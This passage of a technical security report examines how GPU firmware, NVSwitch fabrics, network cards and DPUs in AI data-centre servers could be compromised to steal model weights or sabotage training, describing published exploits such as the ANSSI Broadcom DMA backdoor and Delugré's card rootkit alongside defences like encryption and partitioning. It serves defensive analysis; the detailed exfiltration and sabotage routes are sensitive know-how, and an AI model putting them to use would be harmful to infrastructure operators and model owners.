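Lu and colleagues point out that a signature check before loading the firmware would have to run inside the trusted component, because the attacker controls the kernel. The code that handles firmware is about 60,000 lines long, while the trusted component has only about 5,000. Moving all of that code inside would make the component 13 times as large and give attackers many more potential bugs to exploit.

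Hasan's FAARM puts the check in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm CPU. The kernel driver would no longer load the firmware itself. It would pass a package to the secure monitor, containing the firmware, its version number and a signature from the vendor. The monitor would then:

1. calculate a hash of the firmware and check the signature with a public key stored on the device
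2. reject the package unless its version is higher than the last one it accepted
3. copy the firmware into the microcontroller's memory
4. lock that memory against changes and record the new version number.

Hashing and checking the signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average over 100 runs, and locking took another 0.22. The total of 1.56 milliseconds is under 2% of a GPU's typical startup time, which Hasan puts at more than 100 milliseconds.

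These figures come from a software emulation run on Google Colab, a cloud service, without a Mali GPU. They are a plausible estimate of how long the cryptography takes, since almost any modern processor can check one signature quickly. They don't include the time needed to copy firmware into a real GPU and lock its memory. The emulation also doesn't resolve the difficulty Lu and colleagues raised, because it doesn't show how much of the 60,000 lines a real secure monitor would need.

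FAARM blocked all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 attempts to load an old version. But Hasan wrote both the attacks and the emulated hardware, so this shows only that the procedure rejects what it was meant to reject. The version rule is also wrong because it accepts only versions higher than the recorded one. After installing version 5, the device would refuse to load it at the next startup. A real implementation would have to accept the recorded version too, and copy the package into protected memory before checking it, as the H100 does with its own firmware.

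Even a correct version of FAARM would not protect genuine firmware from malicious input. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-45198* describes GPU firmware that used a pointer from memory controlled by the ordinary operating system. An attacker who controls that system's kernel could change the pointer and corrupt the firmware's data without altering its signed code.

### Persistent implants in data-centre GPUs

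Apparently, no one has publicly demonstrated hostile code that survives a reinstall in the flash of a current data-centre GPU, and no investigator has publicly reported finding such an implant in use. Among the closest demonstrations, Zhu and colleagues ran altered microcode on an old data-centre card, but it disappeared at the next restart. MOLE's firmware is a file on the host, so reinstalling a clean system removes it. The hobbyists' tools write to flash, which survives a reinstall, but on recent cards they can install only images that NVIDIA's signature check accepts.

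The hobbyists' experience is moderately good evidence that the check works. Many owners wanted to edit their cards' settings, and after almost ten years the best public tools still could not install an edited image on an Ampere or Ada card. But hobbyists had little reason to try to run hostile code, and they worked on consumer cards. An intelligence agency that defeated the check would also keep that secret.

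It is also unclear how much of a data-centre GPU's flash the start-up checks cover. If signed firmware reads settings from an unsigned area without checking them properly, an attacker could use malformed data there to take control at every start. The reports about Turing make this worth investigating, although they may not apply to newer designs.

To look for an implant, an owner can read a card's VBIOS with a flashing tool and compare it with a genuine copy. A difference would be a warning sign, but a match would be weaker evidence that the card is clean, because compromised firmware might be able to interfere with the reading, as it can on a hard drive. Reading the flash chip directly with a programmer avoids that problem, but it requires taking the server out of service and is impractical for thousands of GPUs.

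## NVSwitch firmware and memory access between GPUs

A compromised GPU could endanger the GPUs around it as well as its host. The largest AI models don't fit in one GPU's memory, so developers split them across several GPUs that read and write each other's memory over NVLink. Management software configures the NVSwitches that carry this traffic and controls which GPUs can reach each other.

### How one GPU reads another's memory

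NVIDIA describes how this works between GPUs in two different computers, or nodes:

1. A program on the first node reserves GPU memory and creates a handle, which is a reference it can share. The memory also gets a fabric address, which identifies it on the NVLink network.
2. The program sends the handle to a cooperating program on the second node.
3. The second program passes the handle to its own GPU driver, which creates page-table entries that point to the fabric address.
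4. When the second GPU uses one of those entries, its memory hardware recognises that the page belongs to another GPU and sends NVLink packets to fetch or change the data.

Packets between GPUs travel through the NVSwitches, so they never reach the host's IOMMU. Access depends on the sending GPU's page tables, the routes through the switches, and any checks in the receiving GPU.

The 2026 Rowhammer attacks gave an attacker control of a GPU's page tables. On a server with NVLink, this control might let an attacker point a page table entry at another GPU's memory and copy the weights stored there, even with a strictly configured IOMMU. Fabric addresses should limit this between nodes, since a GPU can presumably reach only memory that the other node has shared. NVIDIA introduced "address space isolation and protection" in the Hopper generation for NVLink networks that span several servers. It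 is unclear whether GPUs within a single server have equivalent protection from each other.

### From eight GPUs to 72

According to NVIDIA's guide to its Fabric Manager software (2019, since updated for the B300), four NVSwitches connect the GPUs in a DGX H100. A DGX B300 has two NVSwitches, and each of its eight GPUs has nine links to each switch. In both systems, the NVLink network ends at the edge of the server.

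The GB200 NVL72 extends the NVLink network to a whole rack. According to NVIDIA's partition guide for these systems (2025), the rack has nine switch trays and 18 compute trays with four GPUs each. Each compute tray runs its own operating system. An intruder with root on one compute tray controls its four GPUs, but NVLink physically connects them to 68 more on other trays, where the intruder may have no account.

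These racks also have a feature called Extended GPU Memory, which lets a GPU use a reserved part of its CPU's memory as if it were the GPU's own. Two GPUs share each CPU, and both can reach the reserved area. Their requests skip the stage of IOMMU translation that normally keeps virtual machines apart, so if the two GPUs belong to different tenants, those tenants are no longer isolated from each other. NVIDIA recommends turning the feature off unless each partition (an isolated group of GPUs) consists of whole compute trays.

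### Who controls the routes

On servers up to the Hopper generation, a program called Fabric Manager configures the NVSwitches through a kernel driver. With the B300's generation of switches, a second program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, fills in the switches' routing tables, while Fabric Manager configures routing on the GPUs and manages partitions.

NVIDIA adapted the Subnet Manager from its InfiniBand switches, which connect servers in a cluster. The new NVSwitches also share part of their hardware design with those switches. A bug in the shared parts could affect both.

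The host of a B300 server reaches the NVSwitches through a ConnectX-7 chip that acts as a bridge on the GPU board. The switches don't appear to the host as PCIe devices. The ConnectX-7 chip has the same hardware as an ordinary ConnectX-7 network card, and software tells the two apart by product data that NVIDIA writes at the factory. A flaw in ConnectX-7 firmware might therefore let an attacker reach the switches.

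On a bare-metal DGX server, the two managers run on the host, with root privileges by default. In an NVL72 rack, they run on the CPU of a switch tray, under an operating system called NVOS. An intruder with root on a compute tray therefore doesn't automatically control the routes, but the switch tray that runs the managers is a valuable target because it configures all 72 GPUs.

Administrators can manage partitions from NVOS's command line or from an external program that connects over the network. NVIDIA's NVOS manual lists three modes for that connection: unencrypted, TLS, and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. Mutual TLS is the safest of the three, while in the unencrypted mode an intruder on the management network might be able to read or alter partition commands.

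### How partitions separate tenants

A partition is a group of GPUs that can reach each other, but no other GPUs, over NVLink. Each GPU belongs to at most one partition at a time, and partitions don't share links. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows that the switches' control software configures this isolation, so the isolation depends on that software being trustworthy.

By default, an NVL72 rack has one partition containing every GPU, which suits an owner who runs a single large job. A provider that rents out individual trays has to replace this partition before tenants arrive. The provider can also configure the rack so that no GPUs communicate over NVLink until an administrator creates a partition.

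Administrators can define a partition by the GPUs' permanent identifiers or by their slots. If a technician replaces a tray in a partition defined by slot, the new tray's GPUs join that partition automatically. This simplifies repairs, but someone with physical access could use it to put a hostile tray in a tenant's partition.

In the default multi-tenancy mode, a GPU needs a reset when it moves between partitions, according to NVIDIA's release notes for its 580 driver. The notes also list a "trusted" mode with different rules, but a provider whose tenants don't trust each other should keep the default.

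Full passthrough is one of several ways a provider can separate virtual machines on an eight-GPU server. It gives a tenant both the GPUs and control of the switches. On a B300, NVLink works under full passthrough only if one tenant gets all eight GPUs and the ConnectX-7 bridge. That tenant then runs Fabric Manager and the Subnet Manager. The provider has to check the firmware in the switches and the bridge before the next tenant arrives, as it does after a bare-metal rental.

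On older servers, providers can use full passthrough to divide the GPUs and switches among several tenants. The hypervisor then has to filter the CPU's commands to the switches so that a tenant can't turn on links to another tenant's GPUs. NVIDIA also tells providers to keep the tenant's other PCIe devices from reaching the switches, because a device could bypass the filter by sending the forbidden commands over DMA. The IOMMU therefore helps protect the NVLink network's controls, even though it doesn't check the network's traffic.

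NVIDIA recommends shared NVSwitch mode, in which a trusted "service" virtual machine controls the switches and tenants receive only GPUs. Before a tenant starts, the service machine programs the switches to deny access to GPUs outside the tenant's partition.

In this mode, from the H100 onwards, GPUs in a tenant's virtual machine send special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager in the service machine, for example to request changes that a workload needs. A tenant who could forge these packets, perhaps by compromising the GPU's firmware, could send malformed requests. If Fabric Manager handled them as carelessly as the NVIDIA driver handled the false messages in GPUBreach, the tenant might take over the service machine and with it every partition on the server. Apparently no one has publicly demonstrated such an attack.

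### What an attacker could do at each layer

The table sets out what an attacker could probably do, judging by the documented role of each layer.

| Layer | Where it runs | What it controls | What an attacker could probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver and GSP firmware | Host and GPU | The GPU's page tables | Read or change memory on other GPUs in the same partition, within the limits of address isolation |
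| NVSwitch firmware | Switch chip | The chip's operation | Drop or misdirect traffic; perhaps ignore partition boundaries |
| NVLink Subnet Manager | Host, service machine or switch tray | The switches' routing tables | Open routes between tenants' GPUs |
| Fabric Manager | Host, service machine or switch tray | Partitions and routing on the GPUs | Add a GPU to another tenant's partition |
| NVOS | CPU of a switch tray | Both managers, on the tray that runs them | Do all of this management for a whole rack |

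On a single-tenant bare-metal server, controlling Fabric Manager gives little extra access to an intruder who already has root, because root can normally read every GPU's memory. On a shared rack, an attacker who rented one tray and took over NVOS could gain a great deal by adding their own GPUs to a victim's partition. However, NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running workloads, so the victim might notice.

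Malicious switch firmware would have trouble inspecting traffic, because a Hopper-generation NVSwitch forwards up to 13.6 terabits per second in dedicated circuits, far more than a small embedded processor could read. The firmware might instead reconfigure those circuits. For example, NVSwitches can send one packet to several GPUs at once (multicast), and an attacker might misuse this to send copies to a GPU they controlled.

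GPUs that run a model together often keep their own share of the weights and exchange intermediate results, so intercepting their traffic could reveal users' data but often not the weights. Some training methods do send weights over the links, but an attacker who wanted the weights would usually do better to read them from another GPU's memory.

### Encryption in Hopper and Blackwell

Encryption would prevent a compromised switch from reading the traffic. NVIDIA's documentation describes NVLink encryption as part of GPU confidential computing, so ordinary workloads presumably send their data unencrypted.

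In Hopper's standard confidential mode, NVIDIA treats NVLink and the NVSwitches as untrusted. According to NVIDIA's introduction to Protected PCIe, a GPU would have to encrypt data with its copy engine, the hardware that moves blocks of memory, before sending it to another GPU. This encryption step is slow for some workloads, and the supported configuration gives each confidential virtual machine only one GPU.

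NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode gives all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA treats the switches as trusted in this mode, and it extended attestation to check their configuration as well as the GPUs'.

A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could read this traffic. The attacker would need a rare analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary protocol and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the owner to notice. These obstacles wouldn't stop hostile switch firmware, which needs no analyser or board changes. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who intercepted traffic at the switches might be able to alter it as well as read it.

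Blackwell GPUs have hardware in NVLink itself that encrypts traffic at close to full speed. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode that encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Software support came later than the hardware, and in August 2025 NVIDIA's (2025) release notes still listed only single-GPU confidential computing for the B200. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer later confirmed that the multi-GPU mode worked on eight B200s with the 590 driver.

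NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* now lists NVLink encryption for the eight-GPU B200 and B300 boards. In NVIDIA's tests of a large language model on B300 hardware, turning on confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. The reduction reflects all of confidential computing's protections combined, so NVLink encryption alone should not reduce throughput by more than that. Operators therefore have much less reason to leave the links unencrypted than they had with Hopper.

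The limit of eight GPUs suggests that a GB200 rack can't protect a job across all 72 of its GPUs in this way. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents rack-scale confidential computing as a feature of the rack's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

Encryption also does not protect against a compromised GPU in the job, because that GPU needs the keys to take part. It cannot stop a hostile switch from dropping traffic either.

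### The August 2026 flaws in NVOS and Cumulus Linux

On 18 August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in its switch operating systems. One was in NVOS, and the other two were in Cumulus Linux, which runs on Ethernet switches and doesn't control NVLink.

| Flaw | Product | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24183 | Cumulus Linux 5.15 only | Gain higher privileges from an ordinary account on the switch | 5.16 |
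| CVE-2026-24184 | Many versions of Cumulus Linux | Run code by sending a malformed network frame, without logging in | 5.16, 5.11.5 and 5.9.5 |
| CVE-2026-24185 | NVOS | Gain higher privileges through an unintended SSH login method | 25.0.2.4438 for GB300; 25.0.2.6077 for InfiniBand XDR switches |

AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists the fixed versions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) gives the same two version numbers for NVOS. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026), NVIDIA found all three flaws itself.

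The NVOS flaw matters most for NVLink, because control of NVOS could mean control of a rack's partitions. But exploiting it requires an unusual combination of mistakes. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NVOS SSH Auth Path Bypass in PKA-Only Mode* (2026) explains that an administrator who had restricted SSH logins to cryptographic keys could accidentally turn on another login method. An attacker on a neighbouring network could then get in if the administrator had also kept the default password. Changing that password removes most of the danger, even before the update is installed.

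Of the three vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-24184 is the most serious threat to the rest of the cluster. The bug is in code that handles LLDP, a protocol that network devices use to identify themselves to their neighbours. LLDP frames normally travel only to the next device, so the attacker would probably need to control a server or network card plugged into the switch. CVE-2026-24183 requires an account on the switch, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24183* (2026) rates it 7.8 out of 10.

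An earlier flaw was arguably more worrying for NVLink. In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026) described a bug in NVUE, the management interface that both NVOS and Cumulus Linux use. A user with few privileges could inject a command and gain more privileges. On NVOS, administrators use NVUE to manage the partition software, and the published description doesn't list a default password as a condition for the attack.

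### Independent research on NVSwitch firmware

Outsiders know very little about the firmware inside the NVSwitch chip, and none of these bulletins concerns it. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* describes a rare public example, in which a misconfiguration of the LS10 (the Hopper generation's NVSwitch chip) could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access. The entry lists only denial of service as a possible result and does not describe what that access allows.

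Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s and four NVSwitches, but their system did not support confidential computing across several GPUs, so they tested a single GPU and could discuss NVLink only in theory. Apparently no one has published an analysis of NVSwitch firmware as detailed as hexkyz and SciresM's work on the TSEC.

The lack of published attacks on NVSwitch firmware is probably partly due to cost. Researchers can practise on a cheap graphics card or games console, but NVSwitches come in expensive multi-GPU systems that few universities can risk damaging. The lack of attacks is therefore weak evidence that the firmware is secure.

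## Compromised network card firmware

Network cards are much easier to study than NVSwitches. Arrigo Triulzi demonstrated an implant on a network card in 2008. Several other demonstrations followed, and the best known only required sending packets to the victim's card.

### Inside a network card

A typical card has these parts:

- The PHY converts between signals on the cable and digital data.
- Packet engines are circuits that parse each packet, verify its checksum and decide where it should go.
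- The DMA engine copies packets between the card and the host's memory, or a GPU's.
- One or more embedded processors run the firmware, which sets up the other parts and handles tasks that the circuits can't.
- Working memory holds packets, tables and the running firmware.
- Flash, or a similar chip called an EEPROM on older cards, stores the firmware while the power is off.

Cards that support RDMA keep page-table entries in their own working memory, which record where data belongs in the host's memory. *Pythia*, a paper on side channels in RDMA, explains that these entries let the cards reach the host's memory without the CPU. Even if the firmware is genuine, a malicious machine can use the card's working memory to work out which data other machines have been reading from the same server.

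Attackers can reach the firmware through packets from the network, or through commands and updates from the host. GSI's *InfiniBand*, a guide from a German research centre, describes routine access from the host, in which the administrator installs a package of firmware tools and then addresses the card by its PCIe identifier. A tenant with a virtual function can also send the card some commands, so bugs such as the ConnectX command-interface flaws CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 matter.

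### From a packet to a kernel backdoor

In 2010 researchers at ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, took over a computer by sending packets to its network card. *Can you still trust your network card?*, by Duflot, Perez and colleagues, describes the attack on a Broadcom NetXtreme, a card that HP and Dell built into many desktops and laptops. The flaw was in the card's support for Alert Standard Format (ASF), a protocol for managing a computer remotely even when its disks or operating system have failed. The card answers ASF packets itself without passing them to the operating system, so a firewall running there can't block them.

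A management console must log in before it can send the card commands, and one of the login messages contains a username. The standard limits the name to 16 characters, but the message gives its length in a single byte, which allows values up to 255. When the researchers sent a name over 16 characters, the card crashed, and the host could then send packets but not receive them. They built a debugger to run the card's processor one instruction at a time and found that the name could overwrite a return address, making the processor jump to code in their packet. The username had room for only a short program, so they put the rest in an ordinary packet they had sent earlier, which was still in the card's memory.

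The bug was in the login code, so the attacker didn't need a password. But the attack worked only if ASF was on and the attacker's UDP packets could reach the card. The researchers acknowledged that few cards supported ASF and fewer had it enabled. The attack also relied on fixed memory addresses, so it worked only on one model with one firmware version.

Once they controlled the card, the researchers used DMA to put a backdoor in the Linux kernel. The card's DMA engine follows a list of descriptors, each of which gives a host address and a length for one packet. By changing an address in the list, the attacker's code could make the card write a packet of its choice anywhere in the host's memory. Duflot and colleagues described this as "(almost) reliable". Their demonstration had three steps:

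1. The card wrote a small program to address 0, at the very start of memory.
2. It changed the kernel function that handles pings so that the function jumped to this program.
3. The attacker sent a special ping, and the host opened a remote shell.

The card could redirect the host's traffic or interfere with the set-up of encrypted connections without touching the host's memory. On the Dell machines, the manufacturer had disabled remote power control but left the card connected to the bus that carries power commands, so the attacker's code could still restart the computer.

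The vendors patched the flaw, CVE-2010-0104. The researchers also recommended turning ASF off, blocking its ports on the network and using an IOMMU. A year later, in *Run-time firmware integrity verification*, Duflot, Perez and Morin showed a kernel log in which the IOMMU rejected a card's attempt to write to address 0, the location the backdoor had used. They warned that a compromised card might still attack other peripherals.

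Accelerator servers are more widely exposed, because every card on a training cluster's RDMA network has to process RDMA packets from other machines, whereas ASF was off on most computers. Dedicated circuits probably do most of that processing, and it's unclear how much of it an attacker could force the firmware to do instead. Apparently no one has publicly demonstrated taking over a ConnectX card by sending it packets.

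### Delugré's rootkit

Later in 2010, Guillaume Delugré of the French company Sogeti put his own firmware on the same family of Broadcom cards, this time from the host. The card let the host read and write its registers, working memory and EEPROM over PCI, so anyone with root could replace the firmware without exploiting a bug (Delugré, 2011, *Closer to metal*).

The hard part was understanding the card, because Broadcom's published specifications were incomplete and didn't document the layout of the EEPROM. Delugré copied the running firmware, which was neither encrypted nor obfuscated, and worked out the layout from its code. To learn how the card started, he reset it, stopped its processor as quickly as he could and found it running code from a ROM that the host couldn't read directly. An undocumented register held the instruction at the processor's current address, so he moved that address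 through the ROM and copied each instruction from the register.

The ROM loads a program from the EEPROM, and that program configures the card and loads a second one. Neither the ROM nor the first program checks a signature on the code it loads. Each block in the EEPROM ends with a CRC32, a checksum that detects accidental damage, but an attacker who changes a block can recalculate it.

Delugré's rootkit had to share 48 KB of memory with its own stack and the incoming packets, but it could still communicate with an attacker while the computer was shut down. It ran a very small DHCP client to get the local network settings. If that failed, it watched for DNS packets, which contain the addresses it needed. It could send all its packets from a false hardware address.

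He planned to reach the host much as ANSSI had, by changing the addresses used for DMA, though he noted that this was much more complicated in practice. The Register's *Network card rootkit offers extra stealth* reported that the rootkit's main advantage was that it left no trace on the operating system, though this advantage lasts only until the rootkit changes the kernel in host memory.

Duflot and colleagues pointed out that code injected by packets could also rewrite the card's stored firmware, giving a remote attacker an implant that survives a reinstall. A ConnectX card with secure firmware update should refuse an unsigned image from the host. Whether it would also stop code already running on the card from installing an implant depends on what the hardware lets that code write and whether the card checks the image again at start-up.

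### Watching the card from the host

ANSSI next worked on detecting a compromised card while it was running. The host could request a checksum of the card's memory, but malicious firmware could keep a compressed copy of the original and calculate the right answer from it. The host therefore also has to measure the response time, but a network card might pass the calculation to a faster machine elsewhere. Other researchers had tried the method on a keyboard, which stopped responding for up to two seconds during the check.

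Duflot, Perez and Morin, in *What if you can’t trust your network card?*, took a different approach. Their program, NAVIS, ran on the host and used the Broadcom card's debugging registers to step its processor through the firmware. Before each instruction, it checked that:

- the instruction was in an area of memory that normally contained code
- it matched a copy of the firmware that NAVIS had recorded at start-up
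- if the instruction ended a function, the processor would return to the place that had called the function.

NAVIS stopped the card's processor if a check failed. The researchers tested it on a Dell laptop with the vulnerable firmware, where it raised no false alarms over several days of normal internet use and detected all three versions of their attack. The test was small, and the same people wrote the attack and the detector. They admitted that they could mostly only speculate about how well it would work against other attacks.

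NAVIS's constant checking kept one of the laptop's CPU cores fully busy. It didn't slow ordinary traffic, which reached 250,000 packets per second with or without NAVIS, because the firmware didn't handle those packets. The firmware did handle packets for the ASF port, and running NAVIS cut the rate the card could manage from about 11,000 of these per second to barely 250.

NAVIS could not detect an attacker who changed only the firmware's data and left its sequence of instructions intact. It also relied on the firmware being unusually simple, with a single thread and no function pointers, and the researchers would have had to repeat much of their work to support another card. NAVIS also depended on a trustworthy host, so it needed an IOMMU to protect the host from the card. The team concluded in its slides that users still need to trust their network cards.

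The approach would be hard to repeat on a modern card because NAVIS depended on the same open access to the card's internals that let Delugré replace the firmware. A vendor that closes this access makes the card harder to attack, but the owner then has to rely on the card's own attestation.

### Spying through the CPU cache

A strict IOMMU would have stopped the 2010 backdoor. *NICraft* (2025) describes an attack that uses a malicious card to gather information about programs on the host without reading their memory.

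The attack uses the CPU's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The cache is divided into groups of slots, called sets, and each memory address belongs to one set. In Prime+Probe, an attacker fills a set with their own data, waits, and then measures how long it takes to access that data again. A longer time means another program has used the same set and pushed some of the attacker's data out. The attacker learns when a program uses certain parts of memory, but not what is stored there.

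An attacker normally does this by running a program on the victim's CPU. The malicious card has no such program, so it gets the kernel to make the memory accesses. When a sender splits a large IP packet into fragments, the receiving kernel stores them until it can reassemble the packet. A card can invent fragments and control when they arrive. The researchers found that the reassembly code let them target individual cache sets on an unmodified operating system.

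One test of the attack used a covert channel, in which a program on the host and the card exchanged data through the cache, bypassing firewalls. The channel carried 0.1 bits per second upstream and 0.76 downstream. At the slower rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 43 minutes. Sending a terabyte of model weights would take more than 300,000 years even at the faster rate.

In the second test, the card detected when people were typing, but not which keys they pressed. Across multiple sessions with 20 users, its precision was over 96%, meaning that fewer than four in 100 of the periods it identified as typing were false alarms. Precision doesn't measure how much typing the card missed.

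An IOMMU would probably not prevent any of this, because the card only has to deliver packets to buffers the driver has given it, and the CPU does the rest. A confined card can therefore still spy on the host, but only very slowly. An attacker who controls a card on an AI server would learn far more from the traffic passing through it.

### The ConnectX-5 and its iRISC processor

The Broadcom research is more than 15 years old and concerns cards for ordinary PCs. The public research closest to the cards in AI servers is on the ConnectX-5, which is three generations older than the ConnectX-8. Mellanox, which NVIDIA later bought, announced the ConnectX-5 in 2016 (AIwire, *Mellanox Advances ‘In-Network Computing’ with ConnectX-5 Adapter*, 2016). The card is still in use, and NVIDIA (2026) published release notes for new firmware in March 2026.

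A ConnectX card's firmware runs on a processor called iRISC, for which NVIDIA has published no manual, so even someone with a complete copy of the firmware can't tell what its instructions do. In July 2024, Rudloff, Svensson and Søholm told the Linux networking developers in *ConnectX/iRISC research* (2024) that their small Danish hacker group had spent about half a year working out the instruction set. They had just presented the results at the hacker camp BornHack, whose programme entry, *Reverse engineering a high-end NIC* (2024), described iRISC as a custom architecture. They asked NVIDIA for documentation or source code and said they had no idea what vulnerabilities their work might help people find.

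The group began with patterns in the firmware. According to Rudloff (2025), these suggested a processor design similar to MIPS, but at first the researchers could identify only a few instructions. They then found the code for SHA-256, a standard hash function. Its steps are public, so the researchers could compare what the code had to calculate with the instructions it used.

In a later post, Rudloff (2025) used the results to build a module for Ghidra, the US National Security Agency's free tool for analysing software. The module covers:

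- the layout of the instructions, each of which is 32 bits long
- 32 registers of 64 bits, which the processor can also use as pairs of 32-bit halves
- instructions for arithmetic, reading and writing memory, function calls and branches.

With the module, Ghidra turned the SHA-256 code into something close to readable C. The version in the post is simplified, and the group has published a more complete one. Rudloff said the next post would show how to patch the firmware and run the group's own code on a ConnectX-5, but that post apparently has not appeared.

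The work may apply to other ConnectX generations. The message *mlx5_core irisc not responding* (Kardashevskiy, 2020) shows a Linux driver reporting an iRISC fault on a ConnectX-4. It's unclear whether the ConnectX-8 has the same processor, but if it does, much of what the group learned about the instruction set should still be useful.

Three people working for half a year is at most one and a half person-years, and probably much less if they did it in their spare time. That is similar to the ten person-months spent on the academic hard-drive backdoor. The work only made the firmware readable, but the tools are free, so the next team can start by looking for bugs. Understanding the firmware completely takes far more work. A talk listed by CCC, the German hacker association, describes several years of intensive work to reverse engineer the firmware of a Broadcom network card on a server board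 well enough to replace it. But an attacker might need only one exploitable bug and a small modification.

The research mainly makes bugs in genuine ConnectX firmware easier to find, for both defenders and attackers. It does not defeat the firmware's signature check.

### A compromised card in a training cluster

Suppose an attacker controls one ConnectX-8 card in a DGX B300 server that is training a model together with hundreds of other servers. At regular intervals, the GPUs combine their gradients, the changes that each has calculated for the model's weights. They mostly use GPUDirect RDMA, which moves the data from one GPU's memory to another's through two network cards. Some training methods also divide the weights among servers and send them over the network when a GPU needs them.

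RDMA has its own permissions, which the network cards enforce. When a program registers a block of memory, it gets a key for that block and gives the key and the address to the machines allowed to use the block. Their cards include both in each request, and the receiving card checks them. A compromised card might ignore the permissions that protect its own server's memory, and it also handles the keys to memory on other servers.

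The card could copy the traffic that passes through it. As with a hostile NVSwitch, the attacker would probably have to reprogram the circuits that handle traffic, in this case the packet engines, to duplicate selected traffic. Even at 1 Gb/s, copying a terabyte would take only a little over two hours. A training network usually has no direct route to the internet, however, so the attacker would also need another compromised machine to receive the copies.

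A compromised card could easily hide altered data from the network, because it calculates the packet's checksum after making the change. Since the servers combine their gradients, an error from one card can affect the whole model. Crude changes might show up as a sudden rise in training error. Small changes are harder to notice, but an attacker would also find it difficult to design them to make the finished model behave in a particular way.

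Sabotage by delaying packets would be much simpler. GPUs in a synchronised training job wait for each other at every step, so a single compromised network card could slow hundreds of servers. Administrators might well attribute the slowdown to a faulty cable.

The card could also inject RDMA requests into its host's existing connections, using the correct keys and sequence numbers. These requests would look genuine to an uncompromised card at the other end. The attacker could overwrite any memory, including GPU memory, that the other server had opened for writing on those connections. They would need to find a bug to overwrite anything else.

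With the relaxed IOMMU and ACS settings common on bare-metal AI servers, a compromised card could reach everything in the open memory windows of its own server's GPU over PCIe, without using the network. Registering only a particular buffer may not restrict this access, because the card itself enforces the registered bounds. An attacker who wanted model weights would probably prefer this to collecting them from network traffic.

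### What encryption would prevent

Encryption between endpoints protects data from a compromised network card only if the card cannot access the keys. Encryption performed on the card protects data from hostile switches and tapped cables, but not from the card itself. The GPU or CPU can instead encrypt and authenticate each message before the card receives it.

| What the compromised card does | Encryption on the card | Encryption on the GPU or CPU |
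|---|---|---|
| Copies traffic | Doesn't prevent it | Hides the contents, but not the size and timing of messages |
| Alters traffic | Doesn't prevent it | The receiver detects the change |
| Delays or drops traffic | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it |
| Repeats an old message | Doesn't prevent it | The receiver detects it if the authentication covers a message number |
| Injects RDMA writes | Doesn't prevent it | The receiver can reject the data, but the write may already have overwritten a buffer |
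| Reads or writes its own server's GPU memory | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it, because the GPU has to decrypt the data to use it |

The message number is easy to overlook. Duflot and colleagues noticed that ASF's integrity check left it out.

Injected writes are a problem because an RDMA write changes memory before any software on the receiving side can examine it. A safer design would let the card write only to a temporary buffer. The GPU would then check and decrypt the data while copying it to memory that the card can't reach. GPUDirect RDMA was meant to avoid this extra copy, and encryption uses GPU time. Ordinary encryption would also prevent network switches from adding up gradients in transit, as they do in some clusters.

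Giantsidi (2025) describes TNIC, a design that keeps authentication on the network card but puts it in a hardware component small enough to verify mathematically. The component lets a recipient prove to others who sent a message and prevents a sender from telling different recipients different things. If the rest of the card could not access the component's keys, hostile firmware would have much more trouble forging messages. But TNIC deliberately provides only those two guarantees, not secrecy, so a compromised card could still copy the traffic.

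## BlueField DPUs as an isolation boundary and a target

Cloud providers also use network cards to protect themselves from their tenants. On a bare-metal server, software on the host can't enforce the provider's rules, because the tenant has root and can change or delete it. Many providers therefore run that software on a DPU. The DPU controls which machines the tenant can reach and can also supply the tenant's storage.

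*SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to resources across a data-centre network, compares such cards to a reference monitor, the classic model of a security check. The card can check every request that passes through it, and the host can submit requests but can't alter the checks. Amazon's Nitro cards and NVIDIA's BlueField already run security functions where the host can't tamper with them. The classic model also requires the checking component to be small enough to analyse completely. A BlueField is far from meeting this requirement because it runs Linux and many services.

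### How traffic passes through the card

Four parts of a BlueField-3 matter most for isolation:

- The **Arm cores** run Linux and the provider's services. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) gives a maximum of 16 cores. The BlueField-2 has eight, according to *A Comprehensive Study on Optimizing Systems with Data Processing Units* (2023).
- The **ConnectX-7 core** sends and receives packets and handles RDMA.
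- The **embedded switch** directs packets between the host, the Arm cores and the network.
- The card's own **BMC** lets administrators manage the card without going through the host.

The card also has circuits for encryption and compression, and it can run storage protocols itself.

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes how a virtual switch, a program on the Arm cores, controls the host's traffic:

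1. The host sends the first packet of a new connection, and the packet goes to the Arm cores.
2. The virtual switch classifies the packet and decides what to do with the connection.
3. It adds a matching rule to the embedded switch.
4. The embedded switch handles the remaining packets without the Arm cores.

Forwarding packets by rules in the embedded switch is much faster than sending every packet through the Arm cores. However, a provider that withdraws a permission also has to remove the matching rules from the switch, or existing connections may continue. The IOMMU's cached translations cause a similar problem.

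At start-up, the card blocks the host's network access until the virtual switch has loaded its default rules. If the Arm cores fail to start, that access stays blocked. Once the default rules load, the host's traffic starts automatically, so the provider needs its own policy in place before a tenant arrives.

### NIC, DPU and Zero Trust modes

A BlueField-3 protects the provider from the host only in some of its modes.

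| Mode | Arm cores | Who controls the card | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Inactive | The host | SuperNICs, the models NVIDIA sells for traffic between GPUs |
| DPU | Active | The Arm cores, but the host's administrator can still reconfigure the card | DPU models |
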